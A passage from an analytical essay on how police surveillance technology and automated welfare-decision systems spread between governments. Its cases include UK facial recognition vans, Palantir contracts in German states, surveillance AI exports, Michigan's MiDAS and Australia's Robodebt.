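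The suspension did not spread, and four other forces began using live facial recognition at around the same time. They may have had good reason to go ahead. Essex used software from Corsight, an Israeli company, while the Met and South Wales used software from NEC of Japan, and the Home Office says independent testers have checked the algorithm in the vans it pays for. But forces that get their equipment from central government are also likely to rely on its assurances, and to pay less attention to neighbouring forces.

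### A law that followed the vans

The government's consultation on a legal framework ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The government announced the 40 vans before the consultation closed. In April the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's policy by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped for half an hour after the software misidentified him as his brother. The judges considered only whether the policy was lawful, and said that decisions about how the police work were not theirs to make.

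In November 2026 the government promised a law that would allow police to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and every force would have to follow a single code of practice. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the existing oversight commissioner supports the plan but wants the law to define the safeguards. Ten years after the first trial, well over a dozen forces were using the technology under rules that the police had mostly written themselves. The law might encourage cautious chief constables to adopt it too.

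In Scotland, policing is the responsibility of the Scottish Parliament, and a single national force has covered the country since 2013. Police Scotland had planned to introduce live facial recognition, but shelved the plan after a parliamentary committee found no justifiable basis for investing in it in February 2020. Scotland then created a biometrics commissioner and a statutory code of practice, before its police had used the technology. Police Scotland reopened the question in 2025 by consulting the public. The planned statute covers only England and Wales, as did the Home Office's offer of vans. Scottish officers could watch English and Welsh forces use the cameras for almost a decade, yet their force did not adopt them, which suggests that the example of neighbouring forces was a weak influence on its own.

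### How systems reach a buyer

American cities have no equivalent of the Home Office to supply them with vans. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who handled technology purchases or oversight in seven cities, five of which could not build AI systems themselves. In a full procurement, the city writes down what it needs and invites proposals. A committee scores them, the best suppliers give demonstrations, and the city negotiates a contract, which in some cities the council must approve. Employees described several ways to skip most of these steps.

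The simplest way to avoid central review is to spend very little. Below a certain price, which differs from city to city, staff can often buy a tool with a government payment card without telling anyone. In many places, free software and gifts also fall under this limit. Palantir, an American data analysis company, donated a predictive policing system to New Orleans. One city in the study sent even donations through a central review, but an IT director elsewhere said his department often learned of small purchases only afterwards.

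Vendors have used free trials to spread their products. Clearview AI, whose face search Leander's police ran for Austin, gave free trials to individual officers. BuzzFeed News (2021) found that people at about 1,800 public agencies had used or tested the software, in some cases without their superiors' knowledge. In 2017 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, offered every American police officer a free body-worn camera and video storage for a year. A department that accepts has to decide a year later whether to take the cameras away from its officers, which is harder than declining to buy them.

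A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated with the supplier, which American officials call piggybacking. This is legal and saves months of work, but one government's purchase can then directly cause another's without the two discussing whether the system is any good. The second city usually takes the contract as it stands, so if the first asked for no audit rights or limits on data sharing, the second gets none. Johnson and colleagues found cities adding clauses on testing and incidents to their standard contracts, many of them from templates by the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments. These clauses do not cover systems that a city buys by piggybacking or with a payment card, so a use can spread separately from the rules meant for it.

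The study cannot show how common these routes are, because the researchers found the cities through personal contacts and the sample leans towards large ones. The employees' accounts do show how much buyers depend on sellers for information. When one city bought a chatbot, its staff did not ask whether it might give wrong answers, and the company did not bring it up.

Vendors also recruit their customers to promote their products. In 2013 SF Weekly reported that PredPol, the predictive policing company, had given police departments discounts in return for recommending the software to other forces and appearing at joint press events. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that Taser had paid the travel costs of police chiefs who spoke at its promotional conferences, and had hired some recently retired chiefs as consultants within months of their cities signing contracts. A chief who hears a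 colleague praise a camera at such a conference is partly learning from a peer, since the colleague may sincerely like the product. But the company chose the speaker, and presumably did not invite chiefs who regretted their purchase.

### Grants for body-worn cameras

Body-worn cameras suggest how far money alone can spread police technology. In December 2014, four months after the killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, President Obama proposed spending $75 million over three years to help police buy 50,000 cameras. In September 2015 the Justice Department awarded just over $23 million to 73 agencies in 32 states. Departments had to apply, match the federal money with their own resources, and have a plan for policy and training before buying any cameras.

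The 73 winners of the first round were about 1% of the roughly 7,000 agencies that had the cameras by 2016, so federal grants cannot have paid for most of the spread, even allowing for later rounds and the size of some winning departments. Some of the link between grants and adoption in the study of 139 departments may exist because departments that already wanted cameras were more likely to apply. A grant programme can also influence departments that receive no money, because it shows that the federal government approves.

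The money covered the purchase better than the running costs. By 2019 some small departments had given up their cameras because they could not afford to store the video. The British vans will also have running costs, mainly for the officers who have to stand beside them and decide whom to stop. The number of forces that own a van could therefore stay at its maximum while use of the vans falls.

### Palantir in the German states

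Each of Germany's 16 states runs its own police and writes its own police law. Palantir's Gotham software links databases that the police previously had to search one by one, such as case files, weapons registers and residents' records, and shows connections between people. The records cover witnesses as well as suspects. Herbert Reul, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, says the software lets investigators gather in minutes what used to take them weeks.

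DW dates Hesse's use to 2017 and Bavaria's to 2024, and Logan, in *Palantir*, puts North Rhine-Westphalia between them.

| State | Start of use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 2017 | Licence due to end in 2027 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2019–20 | Changing to a German supplier when the contract ends in October 2027 |
| Bavaria | 2024 | Contract ends in April 2027, with up to four one-year extensions possible |
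| Baden-Württemberg | Due to start by the end of 2026 | Contract to 2030; wants a European replacement by then |

Three of Hesse's six neighbours later adopted the software, and none of the nine states farther away did. If three of the 15 states had adopted at random, the chance that all three would border Hesse is about 4%. This is fair evidence that the pattern is not random, but neighbours' influence is not necessarily the cause. All four states, including Hesse, had an interior minister from the Christian Democrats or their Bavarian sister party when they chose the software, and DellaVigna and Kim found this kind of similarity most predictive among American states. Party is not a complete explanation either, because Schleswig-Holstein has a Christian Democratic interior minister and is among the states that have opposed Palantir.

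Bavaria also made adoption easier for its neighbours by holding a Europe-wide tender and signing a framework agreement that police in the rest of Germany could join, according to heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police*. Baden-Württemberg says it bought through that agreement, according to flyingpenguin's *German Police Breached by Palantir Social Engineering*, a blog post hostile to the company. Only Baden-Württemberg had joined by late 2026. In May 2023 the federal government withdrew from a plan for nationwide use. In March 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, called for a shared platform as a stopgap, without naming Palantir. At least seven states have spoken out against the software, according to heise online's *Palantir under pressure*. An easy way to buy the software evidently has little effect where the government objects to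 it.

### One judgment and sixteen states

On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The two laws used nearly the same words to allow automated analysis of police data to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse had used the power thousands of times a year, but police in Hamburg had never used it.

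The court treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection of the data, because linking harmless records can produce something close to a full profile of a person. How serious the intrusion is depends on what data the police may use and by what methods. The two laws set almost no limits on either, and their wording would have allowed self-learning systems and forecasts of how dangerous someone is. The judges assessed the laws by what they permitted, even though the police did not yet have such technology. The police may use such broad powers only where there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty, and neither law required such a danger.

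Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse's could stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under conditions that included a written justification for each use. The effect on the other 14 states was indirect but probably larger, because the court had described what a valid law would look like. A state could either keep broad powers of analysis and reserve them for identifiable dangers to the most important interests, or restrict the data and methods by statute and use the software in less serious cases.

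Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised the same day to write the state's legal basis around the ruling, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Hesse passed a new law that summer, and Bavaria passed its own in 2024, before its pilot began in September. Baden-Württemberg signed its contract in 2025 and changed its police law later that year. In an event history model, these laws would look like states following Hesse, but each state was responding to the same judgment. The ruling blocked a use at first but made it legally safer to adopt later, much as the Bridges judgment had done in Britain.

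The similar wording also meant one case could bring down two laws. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties organisation behind the complaint, says Hesse's 2018 police law followed a nationwide trend towards stricter police laws. The organisation has since lodged a complaint against Bavaria's law. In March 2025 Bavaria's own constitutional court allowed the use of Palantir to avert danger, but only where concrete facts point to an imminent danger.

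### Replacing the supplier and keeping the use

On 24 November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia announced that Celonis, a Munich company, would replace Palantir. Monroy (2026), in *One of four German states ends Palantir contract*, reports that the new contract runs for up to seven years and costs less than the old one, for which the state is paying €39 million. The software will run only on the police's own systems. Opposition parties claimed the change as their success, but the police will still analyse the same kinds of data. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society said the core problem was the automated processing, whoever supplies the software.

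Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that police forces using such software quickly become dependent on it, and would remain so with a German supplier. Official statements fit this argument. Reul said he would never take the technology away from investigators again, and Bavaria's interior ministry told the Bayerische Staatszeitung that it could not do without the platform until a European alternative was ready. These statements don't prove that the police would solve fewer crimes without the software, but they show why governments are more likely to change the contract than to stop using it.

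The move away from Palantir also has causes that many countries share. In June 2026 the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that France could not accept new strategic dependencies in digital technology, and announced that it would develop its own systems with the French company ChapsVision. *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026) describes governments across Europe looking for alternatives because they worry about relying on an American company with access to sensitive data. ChapsVision says it has since opened talks with almost every government in Europe. If several governments cancel Palantir contracts in 2027, the cancellations could owe as much to ChapsVision's sales staff as an earlier cluster of purchases did to Palantir's.

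### Facial recognition as an export

Governments also buy surveillance systems from abroad. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a database of international deals between 2008 and 2021. They first checked 1,300 references from a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and confirmed a deal in 313 of them. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report and of others from a financial database. A program extracted the exporter, importer and year, and research assistants checked the entries. They found 1,636 deals, including some with private buyers. The main analysis was limited to the 100 largest economies and covered 1,488 deals, 238 of them from China and 211 from the United States. China's deals reached 83 countries and America's 57, according to the researchers'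 summary in the Taipei Times (2024).

Beraja and colleagues estimated how likely each pair of countries was to trade in surveillance AI, and compared this with how likely the pair was to trade in other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomic products. They needed the comparison because China exports so much overall that a raw count would reveal little about surveillance in particular. On this measure, China's lead was larger in surveillance AI than in other advanced technology. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI than their other imports would suggest, and more likely to get it from China. The study found no similar bias towards these countries in American exports.

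Mature democracies imported more in absolute numbers, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But China accounted for a smaller share of the mature democracies' deals, about 9% compared with 26% for the other group.

Beraja and colleagues also matched the deals with news-based records of political unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but mature democracies were not. The autocracies' and weak democracies' purchases had not been rising beforehand, so the researchers suggest that unrest caused them. These countries did not buy more of other advanced goods in those years. The purchases coincided with a broader decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions, though this does not establish that the technology caused the decline.

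This third result is hard to reconcile with the view that exporters drive adoption. If Chinese salesmanship were the main cause, it would be unclear why purchases follow protests in the buyer's country. Sheena Greitens similarly argued in a 2020 Brookings Institution paper, *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, that governments had their own reasons to buy, such as crime, and that policy aimed only at suppliers would miss them. Feldstein's report also found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) questioned the common assumption that AI benefits autocracies more than democracies in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

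Most likely, buyers' circumstances decide when they want a system, and exporters influence which one they can get and at what price. The database is built from deals that companies chose to announce. American companies might keep quiet about sales to repressive governments, but excluding the United States barely changed the results. The findings concern pairs of exporters and importers, so they don't show whether a country is more likely to buy after a neighbouring country has.

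### Separating a push from a neighbour's influence

Sales records would be the most direct evidence. Emails, quotes and demonstration dates are often public records in the United States, and a researcher could add the date of the first sales contact to an event history model. If neighbours' purchases then stopped predicting a town's own, the company's route through the region would be the better explanation. This test can mislead if the company visits a town because its neighbour has just bought, or brings the neighbour's police chief along, since adjusting for the visit would then hide the neighbour's influence. Dates help distinguish these cases, because a visit the week after a neighbour's contract is probably a response to it, while a sales territory drawn up before the contract cannot be.

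Funding rules with a threshold allow a cleaner comparison. Suppose a state pays for cameras only in towns with more than 10,000 people. Towns of 9,800 and 10,200 should be much alike in other ways, so a jump in adoption at the threshold measures the effect of the money. Researchers can then look at the small, ineligible towns next door. If those beside a town of 10,200 adopt more often than those beside a town of 9,800, the larger town's adoption influenced them. The Home Office could make a similar study of its 40 vans possible by publishing how it chooses the forces and when each van arrives. Researchers could then look for a neighbour's influence in forces that start without a van of their own, as Cambridgeshire did.

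State lines help distinguish the influence of state governments from that of neighbouring towns, because money and law often stop at these lines while news, commuters and car thieves cross them. If adoption drops sharply at the line, the cause is probably something the state did. If it declines gradually with distance, neighbours' influence or local conditions are more likely causes. This comparison works poorly for England and Scotland, because Scotland has a single police force that makes one decision for the whole country.

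The choice of product is evidence too. In the 2010s several German states developed their own burglary forecasts instead of buying the one Zurich had tested, which a single company's sales campaign cannot explain. The next two years will provide another case, as three of the four Palantir contracts come up for renewal or replacement in 2027. Bavaria would be a poor test of North Rhine-Westphalia's influence because its ministry was already waiting for a German or European replacement in September, two months before North Rhine-Westphalia's announcement, and because Celonis is a Munich company. Hesse would be a better test. Its government could hold its own tender, join another state's contract or extend its licence, and the tender documents and dates would show whether its neighbour's choice had affected that decision.

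## Automated welfare decisions: spread through shared software and cost pressure

A benefits agency usually automates its decisions by upgrading its claims system, which is less visible than a city buying cameras. The city usually has to vote on the cameras, and residents can see them on poles. Few legislators look at the rule that picks out suspicious claims, and claimants learn of it when a payment stops or a demand for money arrives. The Dutch parliament did not debate the legislation for SyRI, a system that combined government records to find possible welfare fraud, before passing it. In March 2015, Australian ministers approved the scheme later known as Robodebt as one of 51 budget proposals for social services.

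This secrecy makes it hard to tell when governments adopted these systems. Outsiders often learn of a system only through a later lawsuit or inquiry, so the known cases partly reflect where lawyers and journalists have looked. The order in which the scandals broke may have little to do with the order in which governments adopted the systems.

Some of these systems were simple. A federal judge called Michigan's "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". They belong here because they took over decisions that could leave people without their income, and because agencies facing the same pressures can now buy much more capable software.

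### Spreading a year's pay

Michigan's unemployment agency sought new software when it was short of money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor found it had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. In 2011 the agency hired Fast Enterprises to adapt GenTAX, a ready-made software package. The adapted system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases in 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes the process.

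1. The software found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they didn't, the system recorded deliberate fraud.
3. If they did reply, certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even from people who said they had not meant to mislead anyone.
4. The system sent out notices, and claimants had 30 days to appeal.
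5. It then demanded the money with penalties and interest. If claimants didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency took part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account in 2014. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, made up of an alleged overpayment of $7,095 and a penalty of four times that amount.

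Carr says MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people and had an error rate of 93%. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that a state review reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 fraud findings. The 93% rate is for cases the computer decided alone. Staff who handled cases applied the same decision trees, so their involvement was a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

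CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had studied other states' practices for the agency. It recommended that the agency "prorate earnings", or spread a total evenly over the weeks it covered, when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. It is unclear whether that idea came from another state. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, and that the questionnaire make clear that it was about fraud. The agency adopted only the first recommendation.

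The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. The last federal claims against two of the agency's supervisors failed in 2023 because the remaining plaintiffs could not show that the procedures broke clearly established law (Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). In 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

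Australia's Department of Human Services also spread people's earnings evenly over time, on a larger scale. The tax office had records of annual earnings, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they had not hidden income.

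Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no pay. The software would average the A$26,000 over the whole year and calculate A$1,000 of undeclared pay for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The method works only for people whose pay never changes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

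*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report calling for an official inquiry, estimated that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That total appears to include the debts the government had to cancel or refund.

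Michigan and Australia made nearly the same mistake within a few years of each other, but there seems to be no published evidence that either copied the other. Australian officials already matched tax data by hand, completing about 20,000 reviews a year, according to the official inquiry's overview as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). Automation let them do about that many in a week. Both agencies had earnings totals for long periods, paid benefits for short ones and were under pressure to recover money. Dividing each total evenly across the shorter periods is the simplest way to make such records comparable, so the two agencies could easily have thought of it separately.

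### Scoring claimants in secret

SyRI let Dutch agencies, including the tax authority, the police and municipalities, pool their records. A foundation replaced names with codes and ran a risk model on the combined data. It then restored the identities in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the social affairs ministry for checking. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces the system to a 2003 agreement between agencies. In 2014 the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, objected that the proposals hardly limited what data agencies could use. The government largely ignored them. It kept the risk model secret, even from parliament and later from the judges.

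In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the SyRI legislation. According to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the main reason was that nobody outside could check how the system worked. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, since agencies had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The government lost little by giving SyRI up. Agencies had apparently run only five projects, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say it seems never to have been very successful at finding fraud.

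The childcare benefits scandal involved a different agency, the Dutch tax office, which used a self-learning algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed the benefit. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the office €2.75 million for unlawful ethnic profiling of people with dual nationality (Clifford Chance, 2022). The algorithm only helped to choose whom to investigate. The worst harm came afterwards, when the tax office often ordered parents who had made small mistakes to repay everything they had ever received. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

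The number of victims is still uncertain. By the deadline at the end of 2023, 68,376 people had applied for compensation, and officials had recognised 33,335 as victims, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 of the parents who received €30,000 or more were not victims. The compensation scheme was therefore also inaccurate, wrongly paying these parents at least €600 million in total.

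France's family benefits agency has scored the households it pays since about 2010, and sends staff to check those whose scores suggest an overpayment. In 2023 La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, published the code of earlier versions of the scoring system, which gave higher scores to people who had low incomes, were out of work or spent a large share of their income on rent. The agency argues that the score is meant to find payment errors, which are more common when circumstances change often, and that staff make the decisions. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. SyRI's critics had expected the Dutch ruling to matter abroad, and OpenGlobalRights published a prediction that it was "likely to resonate far beyond Dutch borders". France is bound by the same article of the same human rights convention, but its agency kept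 scoring households for years after the ruling.

### Shared instruments and shared code

American states run the Medicaid health insurance programme with federal money. Some use a formula to decide how much home care a disabled person gets.

Idaho introduced a formula in 2011 to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered its release, lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that officials had thrown out about two-thirds of their records as faulty and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's method was unconstitutional, in a case that covered about 4,000 people.

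Arkansas is the clearest documented example of borrowing among these cases. From 2016 it used an algorithm from interRAI, an international network of researchers, to sort people into groups with fixed weekly hours of care. The Verge reported in 2018 that about half of the states used interRAI's tools in some form. Nurses in Arkansas had previously decided the hours, and officials argued that a formula would be more consistent. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit then revealed that the software supplier had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because Arkansas had not given proper public notice of it, and the state moved to another company's assessment.

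*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues that people should have a right to the evidence behind automated decisions, reports that the claimants in Idaho and Arkansas got full access to the systems and won. The access mattered because nobody could have found the coding error from Dobbs's letter.

Unemployment and Medicaid software also moves directly from state to state. Maine and Connecticut adopted Mississippi's unemployment system through a consortium that the federal government helped to fund. KFF Health News found in 2024 that 25 states had contracts with Deloitte for the systems that decide who qualifies for Medicaid. Michigan hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS.

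Contracts for shared welfare software cover ordinary claims processing, and most of what they deliver is uncontroversial. But a supplier can add a fraud score or an automatic rejection to a state's existing system without a new tender. An error in shared code can reach several states at once, though its effects are hard to predict because each state has its own settings.

### What other governments could have known

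| System | In use | Early warning | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | From 2011 | Lawsuit in 2012 | Federal court ruling in 2016 |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | 2013–2015 | Lawsuit in April 2015 | Agency switched them off |
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Government lawyers in 2014 | Solicitor-General's advice in 2019 |
| SyRI | Law from 2014 | Two official bodies in 2014 | Court ruling in 2020 |
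| Arkansas care hours | 2016–2018 | Lawsuit in 2016 | State court ruling |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Recovery until 2019 | National Ombudsman in 2017 | Press reports, then an inquiry |
| French family benefits | From about 2010 | Published code in 2023 | Still in use when critics went to court in 2024 |

Most of these governments could not have learned from one another because they adopted their systems before any had visibly failed. MiDAS was still issuing fraud findings when Australian ministers approved Robodebt. Arkansas began using its algorithm in January 2016, two months before the Idaho ruling.

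The Australian government had a better chance to learn from Michigan in January 2017, when the Detroit Free Press published the error rates of Michigan's system. Australia paused its own system that month after weeks of public criticism, but restarted it later that year and ran it until 2019.

Officials elsewhere who looked into Robodebt in mid-2017 would have found that Australia's Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, had concluded in April that the scheme was operating within the law and government policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original submission to ministers. Neither will face prosecution, because the admissible evidence was not strong enough. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful,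 but ministers did not hear of this when they approved the scheme.

California repeated part of Michigan's mistake. At the end of 2020, after heavy fraud early in the pandemic, its unemployment agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 of them were legitimate. Michigan's failure, in the same kind of agency under the same federal programme, had been public for years when California stopped the payments.

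Amsterdam learned from earlier failures. After the childcare scandal, and after neighbouring Rotterdam had suspended its own welfare risk model, the city tried to build a fair one. It removed sensitive data, tested for bias, consulted welfare recipients and ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, bias returned in a different form, against Dutch nationals and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look, and the city dropped it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported this in 2025. However, Amsterdam's caution came from scandals within the Netherlands, one of which had brought down the national government.

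Even in the Netherlands, the SyRI judgment applied only to SyRI, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that a more transparent system might survive a legal challenge. The government soon backed a new law on data sharing between agencies, which the legal scholar Gantchev described in 2021 as old wine in new bottles.

### The case for automating

Officials still have reasons to automate despite these failures. Early in the pandemic, Michigan's unemployment system was overwhelmed. It paid $39 billion to 3.5 million residents, and at least $3.9 billion of that was improper, according to a state audit reported by Bridge Michigan. Payments to criminal gangs leave less money for people out of work. Delays also do harm, because someone who loses a job and waits ten weeks for a decision may lose their home.

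Officials also want consistency. Two nurses can give the same patient different hours of care, and a claimant can't easily challenge a nurse's impression. Claimants can check a published formula, which is an argument for using one, but Idaho and the Netherlands kept theirs secret.

The measured benefits are mostly in speed. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions receives about 25,000 letters and emails a day, and says software can now sort in a day what used to take staff weeks, so urgent cases reach a person sooner. In Nevada, officials told Gizmodo in 2024 that a Google language model could cut the time to draft an unemployment appeal ruling from hours to about five minutes, with a human referee checking each draft. These figures come from the agencies themselves and measure time saved, not how often the referee catches a mistake, which matters more to the person appealing.

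Evidence of savings from fraud detection is weaker. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, examined the scheme's projected savings and referred in its summary to their "unreality". The projections had counted debts that people did not owe.

### New pressure on American agencies

The budget law Congress passed in July 2025 gives states a strong reason to buy software that prevents payment errors. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits under SNAP, the food aid programme once known as food stamps. From October 2027, most states will have to pay a share that depends on their payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments.

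| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost to a state that issues $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | Nothing |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

The national rate in the 2024 financial year was 10.93%, which falls in the top band. A small improvement would be worth $100 million a year to a state just above a threshold, far more than most software costs. The same law raised the states' share of administrative costs from half to three-quarters from October 2026, leaving them less money to hire caseworkers.

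The law's rules on error rates do not mention AI, and many errors are honest mistakes by families or staff that good software could prevent. But the payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. Federal reviewers count wrongful rejections separately, and those do not affect what a state pays under the new rule, even if software causes them. Software that wrongly rejected eligible families might even improve a state's error rate if those families had irregular pay, since their benefits are the hardest to calculate.

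The older penalty rule compares each state with the national average, so a state can be penalised just because others improved. This creates a form of competition between states, but the new thresholds are fixed and will probably matter more.

In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began a pilot similar to the care-hours algorithms in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee operations, meet Medicare's rules. Medicare says a qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they gain from refusals, though the agency also scores the quality of their work. The government has a strong case for checking some of the treatments. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose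 from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that patients' needs are unlikely to explain.

This pilot has a documented precedent. Private insurers that run Medicare plans have long required approval in advance, and federal inspectors reported in 2022 that 13% of the refusals they sampled were for care that met Medicare's rules. The federal government knew about that problem and went ahead with the pilot, which none of the six state governments chose, using a clinician's review as the safeguard.

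State agencies seem especially likely to use AI both to help people and to control their access to benefits. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared 30 uses of AI and found that federal agencies used it mainly for control, cities mainly for services, and states often for both. Language models make this easier because the same model can explain a form to a claimant and check the answers for contradictions.

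### Why the warnings were weak

Coercion, through federal money and rules, is the best supported of the four routes of influence. It explains much of the pressure in the United States but not Robodebt or SyRI, which national governments chose for themselves. A common cause is a more likely explanation for those two, since similar agencies had similar data and budget problems.

Agencies did learn from others, but mostly about how to automate. Michigan's consultants studied other states, Arkansas adopted an established instrument, and Medicare followed private insurers. Suppliers also spread the same software from state to state, much as police equipment spreads through other governments' contracts. I found no case here in which competition clearly led an agency to automate. Imitation cannot be ruled out, because nobody has tested for it with adoption dates.

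The record suggests that failure in one country did little to deter others, but it comes from a handful of systems that ended badly enough for courts or inquiries to study them. If a government quietly dropped a plan after reading about Robodebt, there would be little evidence of it.

Timing explains part of the weakness, because the harm usually became public after other jurisdictions had adopted similar systems. The failures also looked specific to each country. A foreign official could blame Robodebt on bad arithmetic, the childcare scandal on a harsh repayment law and SyRI's failure on secrecy, and conclude, sometimes correctly, that a better-designed system would be safe. Governments also counted the savings in their budgets in the first year, while the Australian settlement came 11 years later.

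The officials responsible had also discounted domestic warnings that came before either system was fully in place, from government lawyers in Australia and the data protection authority in the Netherlands. A newspaper story from Michigan was therefore unlikely to persuade them.

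## Bans, cancellations and new rules: how refusal spreads

Governments evidently react to each other's failures more in some circumstances than in others. The failure of Michigan's fraud software did little to deter other governments, but in 2026 dozens of American towns dropped licence plate readers, and many of them cited scandals in other towns as a reason.

### Learning from other governments' failures

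Volden (2016), in *Failures*, tested this with American welfare policy. In 1996 Congress let each state write many of its own rules for moving people from welfare into work, under Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. Volden used the paired form of event history analysis on the 50 states from 1997 to 2002 to check whether states dropped a policy when it failed in another state that had it. A policy counted as failing if it did badly at getting recipients into jobs, shrinking the welfare rolls or reducing poverty.

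A state was much more likely to drop a policy after it had failed in another state. The effect was stronger when the two states were ideologically similar, and when the state still using the policy had a more professional legislature, meaning one with longer sessions, better pay and more staff. According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, a summary from Volden's own university, no earlier research had established this link.

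The design requires more evidence than a count of neighbours because it includes how the policy turned out, so it works only if the results can be measured. Welfare agencies count how many recipients find work, but a plate reader programme has no equivalent figure for improper searches. Its failures usually come to light through a reporter, a lawsuit or an unusually careful audit.

A failure elsewhere can, however, matter more for plate readers than it did for welfare. One state's job scheme may succeed even if another's fails, but an officer who uses Flock's network to stalk a former partner may be searching cameras that a dozen other towns pay for. Those towns' councils can't dismiss the case as another government's bad design, as a foreign official could with Robodebt.

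### Facial recognition bans since 2019

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. A count reported in 2024 included bans in 21 cities or counties and one state, Vermont. Nearly all the bans therefore came within about two and a half years.

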